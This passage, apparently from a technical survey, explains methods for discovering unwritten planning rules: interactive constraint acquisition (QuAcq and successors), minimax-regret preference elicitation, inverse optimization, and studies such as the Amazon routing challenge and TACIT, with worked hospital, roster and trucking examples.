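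The language has two relations, "in different slots" and "the first no later than the second". The four operations form six pairs, each in alphabetical order, so there are twelve candidate constraints. The table shows a run of the 2020 version of QuAcq, worked by hand. A dash means the question omits that operation.

| | Ankle | Donor | Recipient | Wrist | Answer | What the algorithm concludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
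| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No | Two of these need different slots |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | – | – | Yes | Ankle and donor may share |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | Yes | The recipient may share with either, so the wrist is involved |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | No | The recipient is not needed for the clash |
| 5 | 1 | – | – | 1 | No | **Ankle and wrist need different slots** |
| 6 | 2 | – | – | 1 | Yes | Their order does not matter |
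| 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | No | This order breaks another rule |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | – | – | Yes | The ankle may follow the donor |
| 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 | – | No | The recipient is involved |
| 10 | 4 | – | 2 | – | Yes | **The donor must start no later than the recipient** |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | The wrist may share with donor or recipient |
| 12 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Yes | Donor and recipient may follow the wrist |

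The algorithm finds both rules in twelve questions, as many as it would take to ask about each candidate separately. The method saves questions when rules are rare among the candidates. If the manager had no hidden rules, questions 1 and 7 would both get a yes and the session would be over.

### How the number of questions grows

*Partial Queries for Constraint Acquisition* (Bessiere, Carbonnel and colleagues, 2020) corrects and extends the original algorithm. It proves that finding the variables of one broken rule takes at most 2 × |S| × log₂ n questions, where |S| is the number of variables in the rule and n is the number in the example. For a rule about two variables, the limit is 8 questions when there are four operations and about 40 when there are a thousand. Finding all the rules takes on the order of m log n + b questions, where m is the number of rules and b is the number of candidates.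 The bound includes b because each yes might delete only one candidate, although it usually deletes many.

They also prove that, for any method of this kind, the worst-case number of questions must grow with the square of the number of variables if the language includes "different" or "greater than" and variables can take three or more values. Each yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit of information, so fewer questions could not distinguish all the possible sets of rules.

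*Learning Symbolic Constraint Representations from Examples* (Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2026) compares QuAcq with two successors, MQuAcq and GrowAcq, on standard benchmarks. MQuAcq tries to learn several rules from each rejected example. GrowAcq starts with a few variables and gradually adds the others.

| Problem | QuAcq | MQuAcq | GrowAcq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job shop, 20 jobs | 784 | 615 | 510 |
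| Exam timetable, 48 exams | about 1,000 | 590 | 489 |
| Nurse roster, 105 places to fill | about 11,000 | about 9,000 | about 5,000 |
| Sudoku | about 9,000 | about 7,000 | about 5,000 |

At ten seconds an answer, 5,000 questions would take a nurse manager almost 14 hours. The roster also has only two rules, which Tsouros, Berden and Guns (2023) describe in *Learning to Learn in Interactive Constraint Acquisition*, where they use the same benchmark. No nurse may work twice in one day, and nobody who works a day's last shift may work the next day's first. QuAcq represents these as 885 separate rules about pairs of places in the roster, 735 within days and 150 between one day and the next. A manager could state both rules in one sentence, which is a good reason to interview the manager first.

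Starting with rules from an interview also reduces the number of questions the algorithm needs to ask. Bessiere and colleagues tried giving the algorithm some of the rules at the start. In a Sudoku variant with irregular boxes, providing the row and column rules, about 80 per cent of the total, cut the number of questions from 6,880 to 1,715. In a problem about assigning radio frequencies, providing a random 90 per cent of the rules cut the number from 1,168 to 13.

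### Guessing the likely rules

If the real rules follow a pattern, an algorithm can ask fewer questions than in the worst case by predicting which candidates are likely. Tsouros and colleagues train a classifier during the session on the candidates that the expert has already confirmed or ruled out. Its inputs include the relation in each candidate and the position of the variables, such as whether they share a row. After a few confirmed rules of the form "these two places on Monday need different nurses", it predicts more of them, and the algorithm uses these predictions to choose its questions. This method needed up to 72 per cent fewer questions than unguided GrowAcq. As expected, it helped little when the researchers generated the rules at random.

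An algorithm can find possible rules in a few acceptable plans before it asks any questions. *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement* (Balafas, Tsouros and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with five correct solutions, collects regularities that hold in all five, and uses a previously trained classifier to estimate how likely each one is to be a real rule. The algorithm then asks questions to test them. It learned Sudoku in 808 questions, compared with 6,672 reported for a version of MQuAcq that started with no solutions.

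Most of the questions test whether a pattern in the examples is a real rule or a coincidence. Five solved Sudoku grids may all happen to have different numbers along a diagonal, for instance, though the rules don't require it. Balafas and colleagues found that their learned nurse-rostering model rejected two-thirds of the valid rosters when they skipped this testing, but accepted every valid roster in their sample when they included it. The paper gives two totals for the questions this took, 275 and 423, so its counts are approximate.

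Belmecheri and colleagues replace the expert with a neural network trained to give the expert's answers. The best version learned from examples chosen separately for each of the true rules, which makes it a poor way to find unwritten rules, because someone had to know them already.

### Getting more from each answer

The worst-case limit applies only to yes-or-no answers. In *Active Constraint Acquisition Using Large Language Models* (2026), Mechqrane and Bessiere let the user answer "no, because…". A language model turns the reason into one or more formal rules, which the user confirms or rejects. If the model extracts nothing usable, the algorithm goes back to dividing up the example. On four kinds of logic puzzle, this method took far fewer questions than QuAcq. The researchers also collected written feedback from 12 people on Sudoku and used it to design a more realistic test, in which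 one sentence could yield several rules.

If the manager gives reasons for her answers, the operating timetable takes four questions instead of twelve. She mentions the X-ray machine when shown a timetable with everything in slot 1, and the transplant when shown the reverse order. She then accepts one timetable with only the ankle in slot 2 and another with only the wrist in slot 1, and those two answers rule out the other ten candidates. This is close to reviewing draft plans, except that the algorithm picks the plans and can detect when it has covered the whole list.

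A reason can still be wrong or incomplete. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) studies AI agents that receive feedback with this problem and proposes a tree of possible rule sets. When the feedback names a rule, the agent adds it as a new branch and tests it before committing to it. If the feedback does not identify the rule, the agent may have to search blindly through a large set of candidates.

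### Minimax regret

A soft constraint has a price, so the analyst needs to know how much the expert would give up to avoid breaking it. Craig Boutilier and co-authors developed a way of eliciting such preferences in the 2000s. It looks for a plan that cannot turn out much worse than the best alternative, whatever the expert's exact preferences are. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) builds up the definition in three stages:

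- The pairwise regret of plan x against plan y is the most by which y could beat x under any preferences consistent with the answers so far.
- The maximum regret of x is its largest pairwise regret against any feasible plan.
- The minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any plan achieves, and the plan that achieves it is the one to recommend.

Suppose roster P costs £9,000 and requires refusing two requests for leave, while roster Q costs £8,000 and requires refusing six. The manager would pay some amount w to avoid refusing one request, but the analyst knows only that w lies between £0 and £1,000. With refusals included, P costs £9,000 + 2w and Q costs £8,000 + 6w. P costs at most £1,000 more than Q, when w is £0, and Q costs at most £3,000 more than P, when w is £1,000. The recommendation is therefore P, with a minimax regret of £1,000.

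The analyst can choose the next question by looking one step ahead, as *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) does. This means working out how much regret would remain after each possible answer, then picking the question that leaves the least regret in the worst case. Asking whether the manager would pay £500 to avoid a refusal halves the range of w, but after a no, either roster could still be £1,000 worse than the other. Asking about £250 is much better because the two rosters cost the same at that price. A yes means that P is at least as good and a no means that Q is, so no regret remains either way.

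As *RIGA* (2023) describes it, the algorithm keeps asking questions until the minimax regret falls below a chosen tolerance. If the manager can say only that a refusal is worth between £200 and £300, the most either roster could lose is £200. A hospital that doesn't mind losing £200 can stop there without learning the exact price.

The guarantee applies only to the plans compared. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that a regret bound for one feasible set does not generally carry over to another, and that the method does not bound the number of questions in advance. Suppose the manager says yes to £250, so P has no regret. If next month the hospital can also choose a roster that costs £9,600 with no refusals, P could be £1,400 worse than the new roster, and the manager has to answer more questions.

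### Questions that a language model writes

QuAcq and minimax regret both choose questions from a space someone has defined in advance. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), by Li and colleagues, instead has the language model write its own open-ended questions and use the answers to infer what the person wants. One reason for this is that people leave things out when they write a prompt unaided. For the operating timetable, such a model could ask how many theatres there are or whether any patient has to go last, even though neither subject appears among the twelve candidates.

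This freedom removes the guarantee of a complete search. QuAcq can prove that it has dealt with every candidate on its list, but a model may run out of questions while some constraints remain undiscovered. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* presents conversation as a way to find out what people want, but that is not evidence that it finds all the rules of an operation. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) uses Bayesian methods, which update the probability of each possible preference after every answer and so measure the remaining uncertainty, though only about the preferences that the model represents.

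The approaches work best together. A language model can suggest relations that belong in the language, constraint acquisition can test the resulting candidates, and minimax regret can settle the prices of the soft ones. (Whether an AI agent stops to ask anything in the middle of a task is a separate problem.)

### When the rule is not in the language

Suppose the hospital has only two theatres, so at most two operations can start in a slot. The language contains only rules about pairs, so it cannot express this limit. The manager again rejects four operations in slot 1 and accepts the ankle and the donor. But she now rejects the ankle, donor and recipient together, because there are only two theatres. She accepts the ankle with the recipient. Only one candidate can now explain why she rejected the three, so the algorithm wrongly infers that the donor and the recipient need different slots.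 It never asks about those two alone in the same slot, which the manager would have accepted. After one more question, it concludes that the donor must start strictly before the recipient.

Every answer was correct, but the learned rule is false. The solver will never produce a plan that starts both operations at once, so the mistake may go unnoticed unless the analyst also shows the expert some plans that break the learned rules.

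When the true rules were not among the candidates, the original QuAcq either learned the wrong rules or could not continue, which Bessiere and colleagues call a "collapse". The 2020 version assumes that the true rules are among the candidates, so it always returns an answer. This simplifies the theory but removes a useful warning that a rule may be missing. An analyst can restore the warning by stopping to ask for a reason whenever the expert rejects an example that breaks none of the remaining candidates.

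A richer language reduces the risk but produces many more candidates. For the 105-place nurse roster, six relations between pairs of places give 32,760 candidates, and a single relation between three places would add another 187,460. Abdellaoui and colleagues point out that nobody knows in advance whether an unwritten rule will be relational, conditional or roughly linear, so an analyst can't be sure which relations to add.

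Mechqrane and Bessiere's method avoids the problem by recording the forbidden combination when it cannot extract a rule. It could record that the ankle, donor and recipient may not all start in slot 1, which is true. But even after it has learned the X-ray rule, it would need eight such entries to cover two groups of three operations in four slots, and none would mention theatres. Most acquisition methods have a similar weakness because they learn rules for one set of variables. In *Generalizing Constraint Models in Constraint Acquisition*, Tsouros, Berden and colleagues (2024) train a classifier to turn such rules into general ones that apply when the number of nurses or days changes.

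Minimax regret can also miss a constraint that the scoring formula omits. If both rosters leave a night with no ventilator-trained nurse and the formula ignores ventilators, the regret can be zero even though neither roster is usable.

### Wrong answers and tired experts

In the benchmark tests, a program that knows the true rules answers in place of the expert, so the question counts assume perfect answers. One wrong answer can eliminate a true rule. If the theatre manager overlooks the X-ray clash and accepts all four operations in slot 1, the algorithm deletes all six "different slots" candidates. It finds the transplant rule and finishes after six questions instead of twelve. The session looks unusually efficient, but the solver may then schedule the ankle and wrist operations in the same slot.

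*Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition* (2023), the paper that introduced GrowAcq, acknowledges that methods of this kind had no way to handle wrong answers. Belmecheri and colleagues have since measured how wrong answers affect accuracy, using their neural network as an imperfect expert. On the nurse roster, QuAcq's accuracy was 37 per cent and GrowAcq's 54 per cent, even though the network had scored 100 per cent, after rounding, on its own test examples. A simpler algorithm that checks the candidates almost one at a time also scored 100 per cent, because each wrong answer affects only one or two candidates. But it asked about 31,000 questions, which is feasible only when a machine is answering. People would also probably make different errors from the neural network's.

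Even a careful expert would probably make some mistakes. An expert with a 1 per cent chance of error on each answer has only an 18 per cent chance of answering 172 questions without a mistake, and would make about 50 mistakes in 5,000 questions. Tired experts presumably do worse. *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (2021) argues that questions about parts of a plan are easier to answer, partly because many of them are about pieces of an example that the expert has just rejected.

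Some apparent errors are not mistakes. Two managers may follow different rules, but *Ontology-Mediated Neurosymbolic Constraint Acquisition from Multiple Stakeholders* (2026) notes that constraint acquisition typically assumes a single authority. An expert may also not know the answer, and a forced yes or no is then recorded as fact. *Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data* (2026) mentions existing research on questions that the user cannot answer. An analyst can at least allow "I don't know" and leave the affected candidates undecided.

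When the expert's time is limited, the answers most worth checking are the yeses that rule out many candidates. The theatre manager could answer question 1 again on another day, with the operations in a different order. This would take her a few seconds and give her another chance to notice the X-ray clash.

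## Learning the rules from past decisions and corrections

When an operation has run for years, its past decisions contain evidence of many of the rules that experts would otherwise have to explain. For example, every roster that a ward has worked is one that somebody considered acceptable. Where planners use a solver, the records may also show both the solver's proposal and the plan that was carried out instead. Learning from these records takes none of the expert's time, and it can reveal rules that the expert would not think to mention or would rather not disclose. But records are harder to interpret than an expert's answers, because nobody made those decisions to explain a rule.

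### Working backwards from a decision

Inverse optimization works backward from plans that people chose to find the costs or constraints that would have made those plans the best available.

Suppose a dispatcher can send a truck to a mill by a 40-kilometre road that includes 10 kilometres of gravel or by a 50-kilometre paved road, and chooses the paved one. An analyst who suspects the dispatcher was avoiding gravel could assign a penalty of 1 to each kilometre and an extra penalty of w to each kilometre of gravel. The shorter road then has a total penalty of 40 + 10w, and the paved road has a total of 50.

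The analyst now needs a measure of how badly each value of w fits the choice. Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, use the suboptimality loss:

Δᵢ(θ) = c(uᵢ; θ)·xᵢ − min { c(uᵢ; θ)·x : x in Sᵢ }

The first term is the cost of xᵢ, the plan the expert chose on occasion i. The second is the cost of the cheapest plan in Sᵢ, the set of feasible plans on that occasion. Both costs depend on the circumstances uᵢ, such as the day's demand, and on the unknown numbers θ, which here means w. The loss is zero if the expert's plan was the cheapest and positive otherwise. The dispatcher's choice has a loss of 10 when w is 0, 5 when w is 0.5, and zero when w is 1 or more.

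With many past decisions, the method seeks the θ that minimizes the total loss. It can't compare each decision with every feasible plan, so it keeps a short list of alternative plans and alternates between two steps. It finds the θ that best fits the current list, then solves each day's problem again with that θ. Any plan that scores better than the expert's under that θ is added to the list. The process ends when no new plans are added.

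If every cost is zero, all plans are equally good and the loss is zero, so the analyst has to fix a scale, as the example does by setting the cost of a kilometre at 1. Even with a fixed scale, a small loss can accompany wrong plans, because two rosters can cost almost the same when only one of them breaks a rule. When Holani and colleagues tried the method on invented shift rosters, the planner's choices came within 0.11 per cent of optimal under the learned costs, but the predicted rosters still differed from the real ones by 5.54 per cent on a similar scale.

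### One decision, many explanations

On another day a detour lengthens the paved road to 70 kilometres, and the dispatcher takes the gravel. This choice has no loss only if w is 3 or less. The two days put w between 1 and 3 and rule out a ban on gravel. If the dispatcher had taken the paved road instead, w would have to be at least 3, and observing more such days could never distinguish a ban from a very large w.

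All of this assumes that gravel is what matters. Perhaps it rained only on the first day and the rule is "no gravel after rain", or perhaps the first driver wanted lunch at a café on the paved road. Each explanation fits both days. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem. It is also why several different repairs could turn the solver's motorless plan into the expert's. More records help only if they include days on which the explanations would have led to different choices. Constraint acquisition algorithms choose their examples for that purpose, but a dispatcher's log records whatever days occurred and may not include any that help.

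A missing constraint makes this worse, because inverse optimization normally treats the feasible set as known and has to explain everything else through the objective function. Holani and colleagues show this with an invented planner who allocates 15 products to three factories, maximising total return but never making more than five products at one factory. When the analyst's model omitted that limit, the method also misestimated the planner's preferences. It gave all three candidate objectives a weight of 1.00, although the planner cared about only one.

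Their remedy is to learn costs and rules together. The analyst supplies candidate rules, and each rule r has a reward dᵣ and a switch zᵣ, which can be 1 only if the plan obeys the rule. The method assumes the planner minimises the ordinary cost minus the sum of dᵣzᵣ, and it learns the rewards along with the costs. In the factory test, the candidates for each factory were "at most one product", "at most two products" and so on. The weight on total return rose to 48.8 while the other two stayed at 1, and the five-product limit received a large reward at all three factories. The method treats every rule it learns as soft, even one the planner would never have broken, and it can't learn a rule that is missing from the candidates.

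### Amazon's drivers

The best-known attempt to learn from real decisions is the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, which Amazon and MIT ran in 2021. Amazon's software computes a route for each delivery van, but drivers often depart from it because they know where parking is easy, which roads are awkward and which stops go well together. Competitors received 6,112 past routes from 17 American depots, averaging 148 stops each, and had to predict the order in which drivers had made the stops on about 3,000 other routes. *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (Cook, Held and Helsgaun, 2022) describes an improved version of the program that won the three researchers the $100,000 first prize.

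They first computed the quickest possible route for 1,107 journeys that Amazon had rated highly. The drivers' routes took 12.9 per cent longer on average, or about 23 extra minutes on three hours of driving. Every stop belonged to a zone with a label such as A-2.1D, and a typical route covered about 20 zones. Drivers usually finished one zone before starting the next, and often went through the zones in a snaking order. One driver went through A-2.1D, A-2.2D and A-2.3D, then came back through A-2.3C, A-2.2C and A-2.1C.

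Cook and colleagues turned these patterns into constraints and checked how closely the resulting routes matched the drivers'. The competition's score is 0 for a perfect match and about 0.92 for a random order.

| What the computed route had to obey | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing except the shortest travel time | 0.070 |
| Finish each zone before starting the next | 0.049 |
| Also keep zones with similar labels together | 0.038 |
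| Also follow the zone order of a similar past route | 0.027 |
| Follow the driver's actual order of zones | 0.005 |

The last row is a benchmark, since nobody knows the driver's order in advance. It shows that nearly all of the difficulty lies in ordering the zones rather than the stops within them. To guess the zone order, the program found a single past route from the same depot that shared many zones with the new one, favoring routes that Amazon had rated highly. Combining several past routes did no better.

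It is less clear whether these rules come from the drivers or from Amazon's software. Drivers adjust a computed route rather than building their own, and Cook and colleagues think the large-scale features of the routes probably come from Amazon's algorithms. Competitors never saw the computed routes, so they couldn't separate the software's patterns from the drivers' changes. A result in *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2022) also suggests that the software is the source. Their team at Amazon Web Services trained a statistical model to predict the next zone label, and it scored 0.0374 on the hidden routes, compared with the winners' 0.0248. The same label can refer to places in different cities, yet training a separate model for each location made little difference, so the model did about as well without local knowledge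 such as where to park.

The zone pattern may still be a real constraint. If the warehouse loads a van zone by zone, a route that keeps jumping between zones would make the driver climb over parcels. An outside team found the pattern from the finished routes alone, so the competition shows that people can recover rules from records without being told them, though it is much weaker evidence that they can recover what drivers know.

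The records were also misleading about a written rule. Some customers had a delivery window, and based on estimated travel and service times, the drivers' routes missed 647 of these windows over the 1,107 journeys. Routes planned without considering the windows missed between 667 and 695. When Cook and colleagues added the windows to their best set of constraints, their routes matched the drivers' significantly less closely. An analyst who learned only from the drivers' routes would conclude that delivery windows hardly matter, but they probably do matter to the customers.

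### Two rules against a table of costs

Holani and colleagues later tested their method on the same data. An ordinary inverse model learns a separate cost for travelling between each pair of zones. Theirs could also learn a reward for staying within a group of zones whose labels share certain parts. The data supported two levels of grouping, but a third made the predictions slightly worse, so they dropped it.

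| | No grouping rules | Two grouping rules |
|---|---|---|
| Distances between zones | 0.0633 | 0.0573 |
| Learned costs between zones | 0.0571 | 0.0533 |

The two rules alone improved the score as much as the table of learned costs, and a manager can read and question two rules. The costs alone did not reproduce the drivers' habit of working in blocks. Without the rules, the predicted routes crossed between the larger groups of zones 24 to 32 per cent more often than the drivers did. With the rules, the number of crossings was within 4 per cent of the drivers'.

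A score of 0.0533 is still far behind the winning 0.0248. The candidate rules covered which zones belong together but not the order in which to visit them. Cook and colleagues had gained a great deal from the order, which they found by looking at lists of labels and noticing the snake pattern. The algorithm could only measure how strongly the data supported rules that someone had already thought of.

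### The log trucks

Abdellaoui and colleagues avoid the need for candidates by not stating the rules at all. In their study of log trucks, a "key" is a particular truck driving a particular leg on a particular day, and an implicit feasibility function gives each key a 1 if it appears in the plans that people carry out and a 0 if it does not. A machine-learning model estimates this function from past plans. The solver then minimises

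Σ cₐxₐ + λ Σ |xₐ − x̂ₐ|

where xₐ is 1 if the new plan uses key a, cₐ is its cost and x̂ₐ is the model's prediction, between 0 and 1. The second sum is the penalty for departing from the predictions, and λ sets its size. With λ at 0, the solver goes back to the original problem.

The researchers trained a linear regression to capture overall trends, a decision tree to capture if-then rules, and a graph neural network to capture rules that connect neighbouring legs. For each key, the combined model uses the most confident prediction, which is the one furthest from 0.5.

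The industrial data came from 48 months of weekly plans at a Canadian forestry company, with about 110 trucks, 50 mills and more than 900 blocks of forest. The researchers trained the models on 150 weeks and tested them on 20 later ones. They generated the corrections with a solver instead of using the planners' own, because planners did not always log their edits and the plans they carried out also contained responses to one-off disruptions. The researchers discussed the usual rules with the planners, settled on five, and had the solver find the cheapest plan that obeyed them while staying close to the original. One rule kept certain trucks away from a certain block, and another stopped deliveries to some mills after a given hour. The planners confirmed that the resulting plans were realistic.

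This means the rules had already been elicited through conversation before any model learned them. The study tests whether a learned function can apply a rule in a large, real routing problem, and the results are good. Every version obeyed the rules in every test week, although Abdellaoui and colleagues note that a large enough λ guarantees this for any model better than chance. The more informative measure is how much more the plans cost than those from a solver that was given the rules. With all five rules in force, the difference was 1.64 per cent for the combined version and between 1.82 and 2.44 per cent for the three single models. The average solving time rose from about 10 minutes to 17. The planners had been spending one or two hours a day on adjustments, and the company was still preparing the pilot that could show how much of that time the method saves.

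The penalty can discourage legs that planners have no reason to avoid. Suppose λ is 200, about the value the researchers recommend, and the model gives a leg a score of 0.1 because planners have rarely used it. Using the leg incurs a penalty of 180 and leaving it out incurs 20, so using it adds 160 more whether planners avoid it for a reason or have never needed it. Similarly, leaving out a leg with a score of 0.9 adds 160 more than using it, which pushes the solver to repeat what people usually do. The intended system would also retrain every week on recent plans. If the penalty wrongly discouraged a good leg, the solver would stop proposing it, planners would have no occasion to put it back, and the next week's data would seem to confirm that nobody uses it.

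Bouscary and colleagues tested two earlier methods like this, one based on linear regression and one on decision trees, and neither ever recovered the true problem. As they raised the linear version's penalty from 1 to 256, its plans became more typical and the share that obeyed the hidden rules rose from 51 to 62 per cent, but the share that were also close to optimal fell from 13 per cent to 1 per cent. The log-truck results look much better, probably because most of the five rules ban particular trucks, places or times, which a prediction for each key can represent. The tests by Bouscary and colleagues also included mistakes in the objective and missing variables.

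### Repairing the formulation

TACIT, the method that Bouscary and colleagues propose, uses corrections to rewrite the formulation itself. A new formulation accounts for a correction if it makes the planner's version optimal or nearly optimal, and the solver's original plan worse. TACIT searches for the formulation that accounts for the most corrections. It first deletes any written constraint that a corrected plan breaks, since the formulation may contain rules it shouldn't. It then alternates between two kinds of search for up to five rounds.

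The first search looks for a cut, which is a linear inequality that every corrected plan satisfies and as many as possible of the current formulation's plans break. It favours cuts with few terms. In one test the hidden rule was that employees 3 and 5 never work on the same day. The solver found a cut that covered only day 7:

0.5x₃,₇ + 0.5x₅,₇ ≤ 0.5

A language model tidied the coefficients and extended the rule to every day, while keeping it specific to those two employees. This is sensible because a rule about two people usually holds all week, and a rule about one Sunday would be strange. The cut for day 7 alone never produced an optimal plan on new cases. The language model generates several versions of the rule, and TACIT keeps the one that accounts for the most corrections.

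Bouscary and colleagues prove that some mistakes in a formulation can't be corrected by any fixed set of added constraints, or cuts. Their proof uses a problem of the following form. Suppose a depot can move a spare truck north, move it south or leave it where it is, and the formulation omits a fixed charge for moving. Prices justify a move north on some days and a move south on others, and on quiet days the truck should stay put. Any added constraint that ignores prices has to allow both moves, since each is right on some days. But on a quiet day all three options have equal value in the faulty formulation, so the solver may move the truck for no reason. The formulation needs a new variable that records whether the truck moved, and a charge attached to it.

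The second search supplies such pieces. The language model is given examples of rejected and corrected plans and proposes a template, a new structure with its numbers left blank for the solver to fill in. In one test, the goods travelled in batches of a fixed size. The language model proposed that shipments might come in multiples of some number L, and the solver found that L was 2. In another, the language model proposed a cap on how much of each customer's demand each facility could serve, without identifying which facility had the problem. The solver found the correct limit of 50 per cent for facility 4 and set every other cap to 100 per cent, which has no effect. After each search, TACIT also adjusts the objective, using ordinary inverse optimization.

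Bouscary and colleagues built 38 scenarios from nine classes of problem, each with a faulty formulation and a known correct one. They ran each scenario five times, using 128 training cases in each run. They counted a run as a recovery only if the repaired formulation gave a feasible and nearly optimal plan in all 256 test cases. For comparison, they gave a language model alone five attempts per run to rewrite the formulation as code.

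| Language model | Runs recovered: alone | Runs recovered: TACIT | Scenarios recovered at least once: alone | Scenarios recovered at least once: TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19.5% | 45.3% | 31.6% | 63.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.0% | 55.3% | 36.8% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 46.8% | 64.2% | 60.5% | 78.9% |

The highest figure, 78.9 per cent, counts a scenario as solved if any of its five runs succeeded. A firm would have to work out which run to trust, so 64.2 per cent is closer to what it could expect from one attempt.

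Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Every version in the next table still adjusts the objective.

| Version | Accounted for all training corrections | Recovered the correct problem |
|---|---|---|
| Objective only | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| Cuts | 33.2% | 14.7% |
| Cuts, generalised by the language model | 33.2% | 17.9% |
| Templates, numbers guessed by the language model | 22.6% | 21.1% |
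| Templates, numbers fitted by the solver | 47.9% | 41.1% |
| Full method | 57.4% | 45.3% |

Results improve most when the language model proposes a structure and the solver fits the numbers in it. Adjusting only the objective, as traditional inverse optimization does, almost never works here.

The difference between the two columns is a rare measurement of the identifiability problem. With cuts alone, a third of the runs accounted for every training correction, but more than half of those runs had not found the correct problem. Even with the full method, at least 12 per cent of all runs fitted the training corrections perfectly and then failed on new cases. The corresponding figure with GPT-5.6-sol is 2 per cent, presumably because a stronger model proposes more plausible rules. More data made surprisingly little difference. The DeepSeek version recovered 36 per cent of runs with 32 training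 cases, 46 per cent with 64, and 43 per cent with 256, so after the first few dozen corrections it was limited by a failure to propose the right rules.

The corrected plans behind these results came from a solver that knew the correct formulation, not from planners. At least half of them differed from the original plans, and each was the best possible plan for its case. Planners editing by hand will rarely find the best possible plan, so Bouscary and colleagues repeated the test with corrected plans up to 5 per cent worse than the best. Recovery fell only from 45.3 to 40.5 per cent.

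But even those poorer plans obeyed every hidden rule. Real planners sometimes overlook a violation, and because TACIT rejects any repair that would make a corrected plan infeasible, one careless correction is enough to rule out the true constraint. The first step is riskier, because TACIT would delete a written safety limit that a planner had broken even once. On records like Amazon's, with hundreds of missed delivery windows, it would start by deleting the delivery-window constraints. Anyone who uses such a method on real logs should first mark the written constraints that it must not change.

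### What tutors do and what they say they do

Language models can also turn records into plain advice without a solver. Cho, Funk and colleagues tested this on mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026). Earlier researchers had collected 700 online exchanges in which a primary-school pupil makes a mistake and a novice tutor replies, and had asked experienced teachers how they would have replied. They had also interviewed four expert tutors using cognitive task analysis and condensed the tutors' account into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it.

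Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the exchanges, with both the novice and expert replies, and asked it to extract how the experts think. It produced eight steps, such as acknowledging the pupil's effort and asking questions that lead the pupil to the error. The researchers then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics, gave them different guidance, and had each reply to five mistakes. They also prompted GPT-4o to score the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. The table shows how far the novices' scores fell short of the experts'.

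| Guidance for the novices | Gap to the experts (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without seeing any exchanges | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the exchanges, limited to three | 0.46 |
| The expert tutors' own account | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the exchanges, with no limit | −0.09 |

With no limit on how many steps it could write, GPT-4o produced steps that reduced the gap by 0.52 points more than the tutors' own account did. It needed both the exchanges and the lack of a limit. In a companion experiment, where GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, the same steps again outperformed the tutors' account, by 0.25 points.

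The title overstates this result. The eight steps scored higher than the tutors' account for caring, but the difference in usefulness was too small to distinguish from chance. The steps told novices to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and around 60 per cent of their replies opened with something like "Good try". In the tutors' account, encouragement was one option in a long list of strategies. That account reads more like a scheme for classifying replies than a guide for beginners, so part of the difference may come from the format rather than from anything the tutors were unable to say. When GPT-4o wrote the replies, generic tutoring tips from a college website did about as well overall as the eight steps, scoring higher for caring and lower for usefulness.

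A language model scored the replies, which could have biased the results toward the winning guidance, since a language model also wrote it. Cho and colleagues had eight experienced tutors rate 40 of the replies and found that their rankings agreed well with GPT-4o's for caring (a correlation of 0.79) and moderately for usefulness (0.54). The main results also held when a model from another company scored the replies.

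The content of the eight steps is more informative about constraints than the scores are. All eight describe things a tutor should do rather than things a tutor must never do. Experienced tutors surely have prohibitions too, but a good reply doesn't show which replies the tutor would have refused to give.

### What never appears in the records

The same gap affects every method that learns from completed plans. A road that appears in no plan may be forbidden, or it may never have been needed. Suppose a permitted road is the right choice in one week out of a hundred, independently of other weeks. The log-truck models learned from 150 weeks of records, and the chance that the road appears in none of them is 0.99 to the power of 150, or 22 per cent. If the network has a thousand such roads, about 220 of them will be indistinguishable from forbidden roads in the records.

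Corrections are better evidence than completed plans because they show an option the expert rejected. If the solver proposed a road and the planner removed it, the road was at least available that day. But one edit often changes many things, and some of those changes only accommodate the others. Like objections to a draft plan, corrections also reveal only the rules that the plan breaks. An unedited plan proves little if the planner was too busy to check it.

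Records contain habits as well as rules. Wu and colleagues list a preference for familiar routes among the reasons that drivers depart from computed ones, and the records of a driver who always takes the same road look the same whether the alternative is dangerous or just unfamiliar. Repetition helps distinguish rules and habits from one-off disruptions, but it doesn't show which of the two a pattern is. People, not the algorithm, should decide whether a habit becomes a constraint. Errors can repeat too, especially when everyone at a depot learned the job from the same person.

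An organisation can make its future records much easier to learn from by asking for a reason with each edit, as Microsoft did with its rack placements. A dispatcher who changes a route can type "gravel, after rain" in five seconds, and that note explains a choice that might still be unclear after months of routes recorded without reasons.

The practical way to use existing records is to ask the expert about each rule learned from them. TACIT suits this because it outputs an explicit formulation. A manager can immediately answer "Do these two people never work together?", but she can't agree or disagree with a neural network's scores for thousands of truck journeys. When several rules fit the records equally well, the analyst can use the solver to look for a case where they lead to different plans. In the gravel road example, that case is a dry day when the paved road is 50 kilometres long.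 A dispatcher who dislikes gravel will still take the paved road, but one who avoids gravel only after rain will take the gravel road.

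## Deciding which rules should bind

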